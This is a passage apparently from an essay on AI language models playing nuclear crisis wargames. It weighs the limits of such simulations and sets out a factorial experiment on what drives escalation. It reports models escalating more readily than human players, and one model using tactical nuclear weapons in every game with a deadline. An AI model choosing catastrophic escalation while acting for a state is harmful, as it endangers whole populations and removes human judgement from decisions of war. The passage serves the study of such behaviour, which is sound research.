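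Real governments can also take time to decide and consult allies, and their leaders have reason to be frightened. League and Dawson point out that wargames push players towards action in a way that reality doesn't. That should affect people as well as models, yet Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar wargames tend to act more cautiously than the models they tested. A model would also be more likely to advise a leader than to replace one. The leader might reject a reckless suggestion, or might rely on the software too much to question it.

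Researchers have few real cases to check the simulations against. No state has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, and Payne notes that this could reflect a strong taboo or good luck. The simulations are more useful for testing whether a change in the rules alters a model's behaviour than for estimating how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war.

### Varying one cause at a time

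Researchers could separate the possible causes of escalation by testing every combination of them in a simulated border dispute between two states. One state, Red, would have no stated aim, an instruction to resolve the dispute on its terms, a numerical payoff that includes the damage from conventional and nuclear war, or the same payoff with a conflict penalty. Four models would each play Red under each objective. Half the games would have a known final turn, though all would have the same maximum length. Red would choose from a menu with as many de-escalatory as escalatory options in half the games and describe its moves freely in the other half.

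That makes 64 combinations. With 20 games of each, researchers could compare 640 games that had a known end with 640 that did not, and reliably detect a difference of about eight percentage points in nuclear use. To detect that a deadline affected one model more than another, the effects would have to differ by about 22 points. Payne's results suggest that differences this large are possible. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines.

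A fixed program should play Blue at first, so that Red's behaviour doesn't depend on which model it faces. Either side should be able to propose a division of the territory at any time, and an accepted proposal would end the crisis. People who didn't know Red's objective would rate its free-form moves on the same scale as the moves on the menu. The researchers would report Red's most escalatory action, the damage, the settlement rate and Red's payoff separately, since a single score could fail to show that a side had surrendered. They should also use the same temperature for all the main games, and repeat some at a lower temperature to see how much of the escalation is noise.

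If League and Dawson are right, the instruction to resolve the dispute on its terms should make every model more likely to use nuclear weapons, in both formats. If the models differ widely even when given a numerical payoff, their own tendencies must matter, because that objective leaves little to interpret. If they differ only when the instruction is vague, training would determine how a model fills the gaps in its objective, and a government could prevent much of the danger by specifying the objective more fully.

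Even this experiment could not test Panda and Reddie's claim about the training text, because commercial models differ in too many other ways. To test it, researchers could take two copies of one open model, train one further on accounts of crises that ended peacefully and the other on the same amount of writing about coercion, and run both through the same games.
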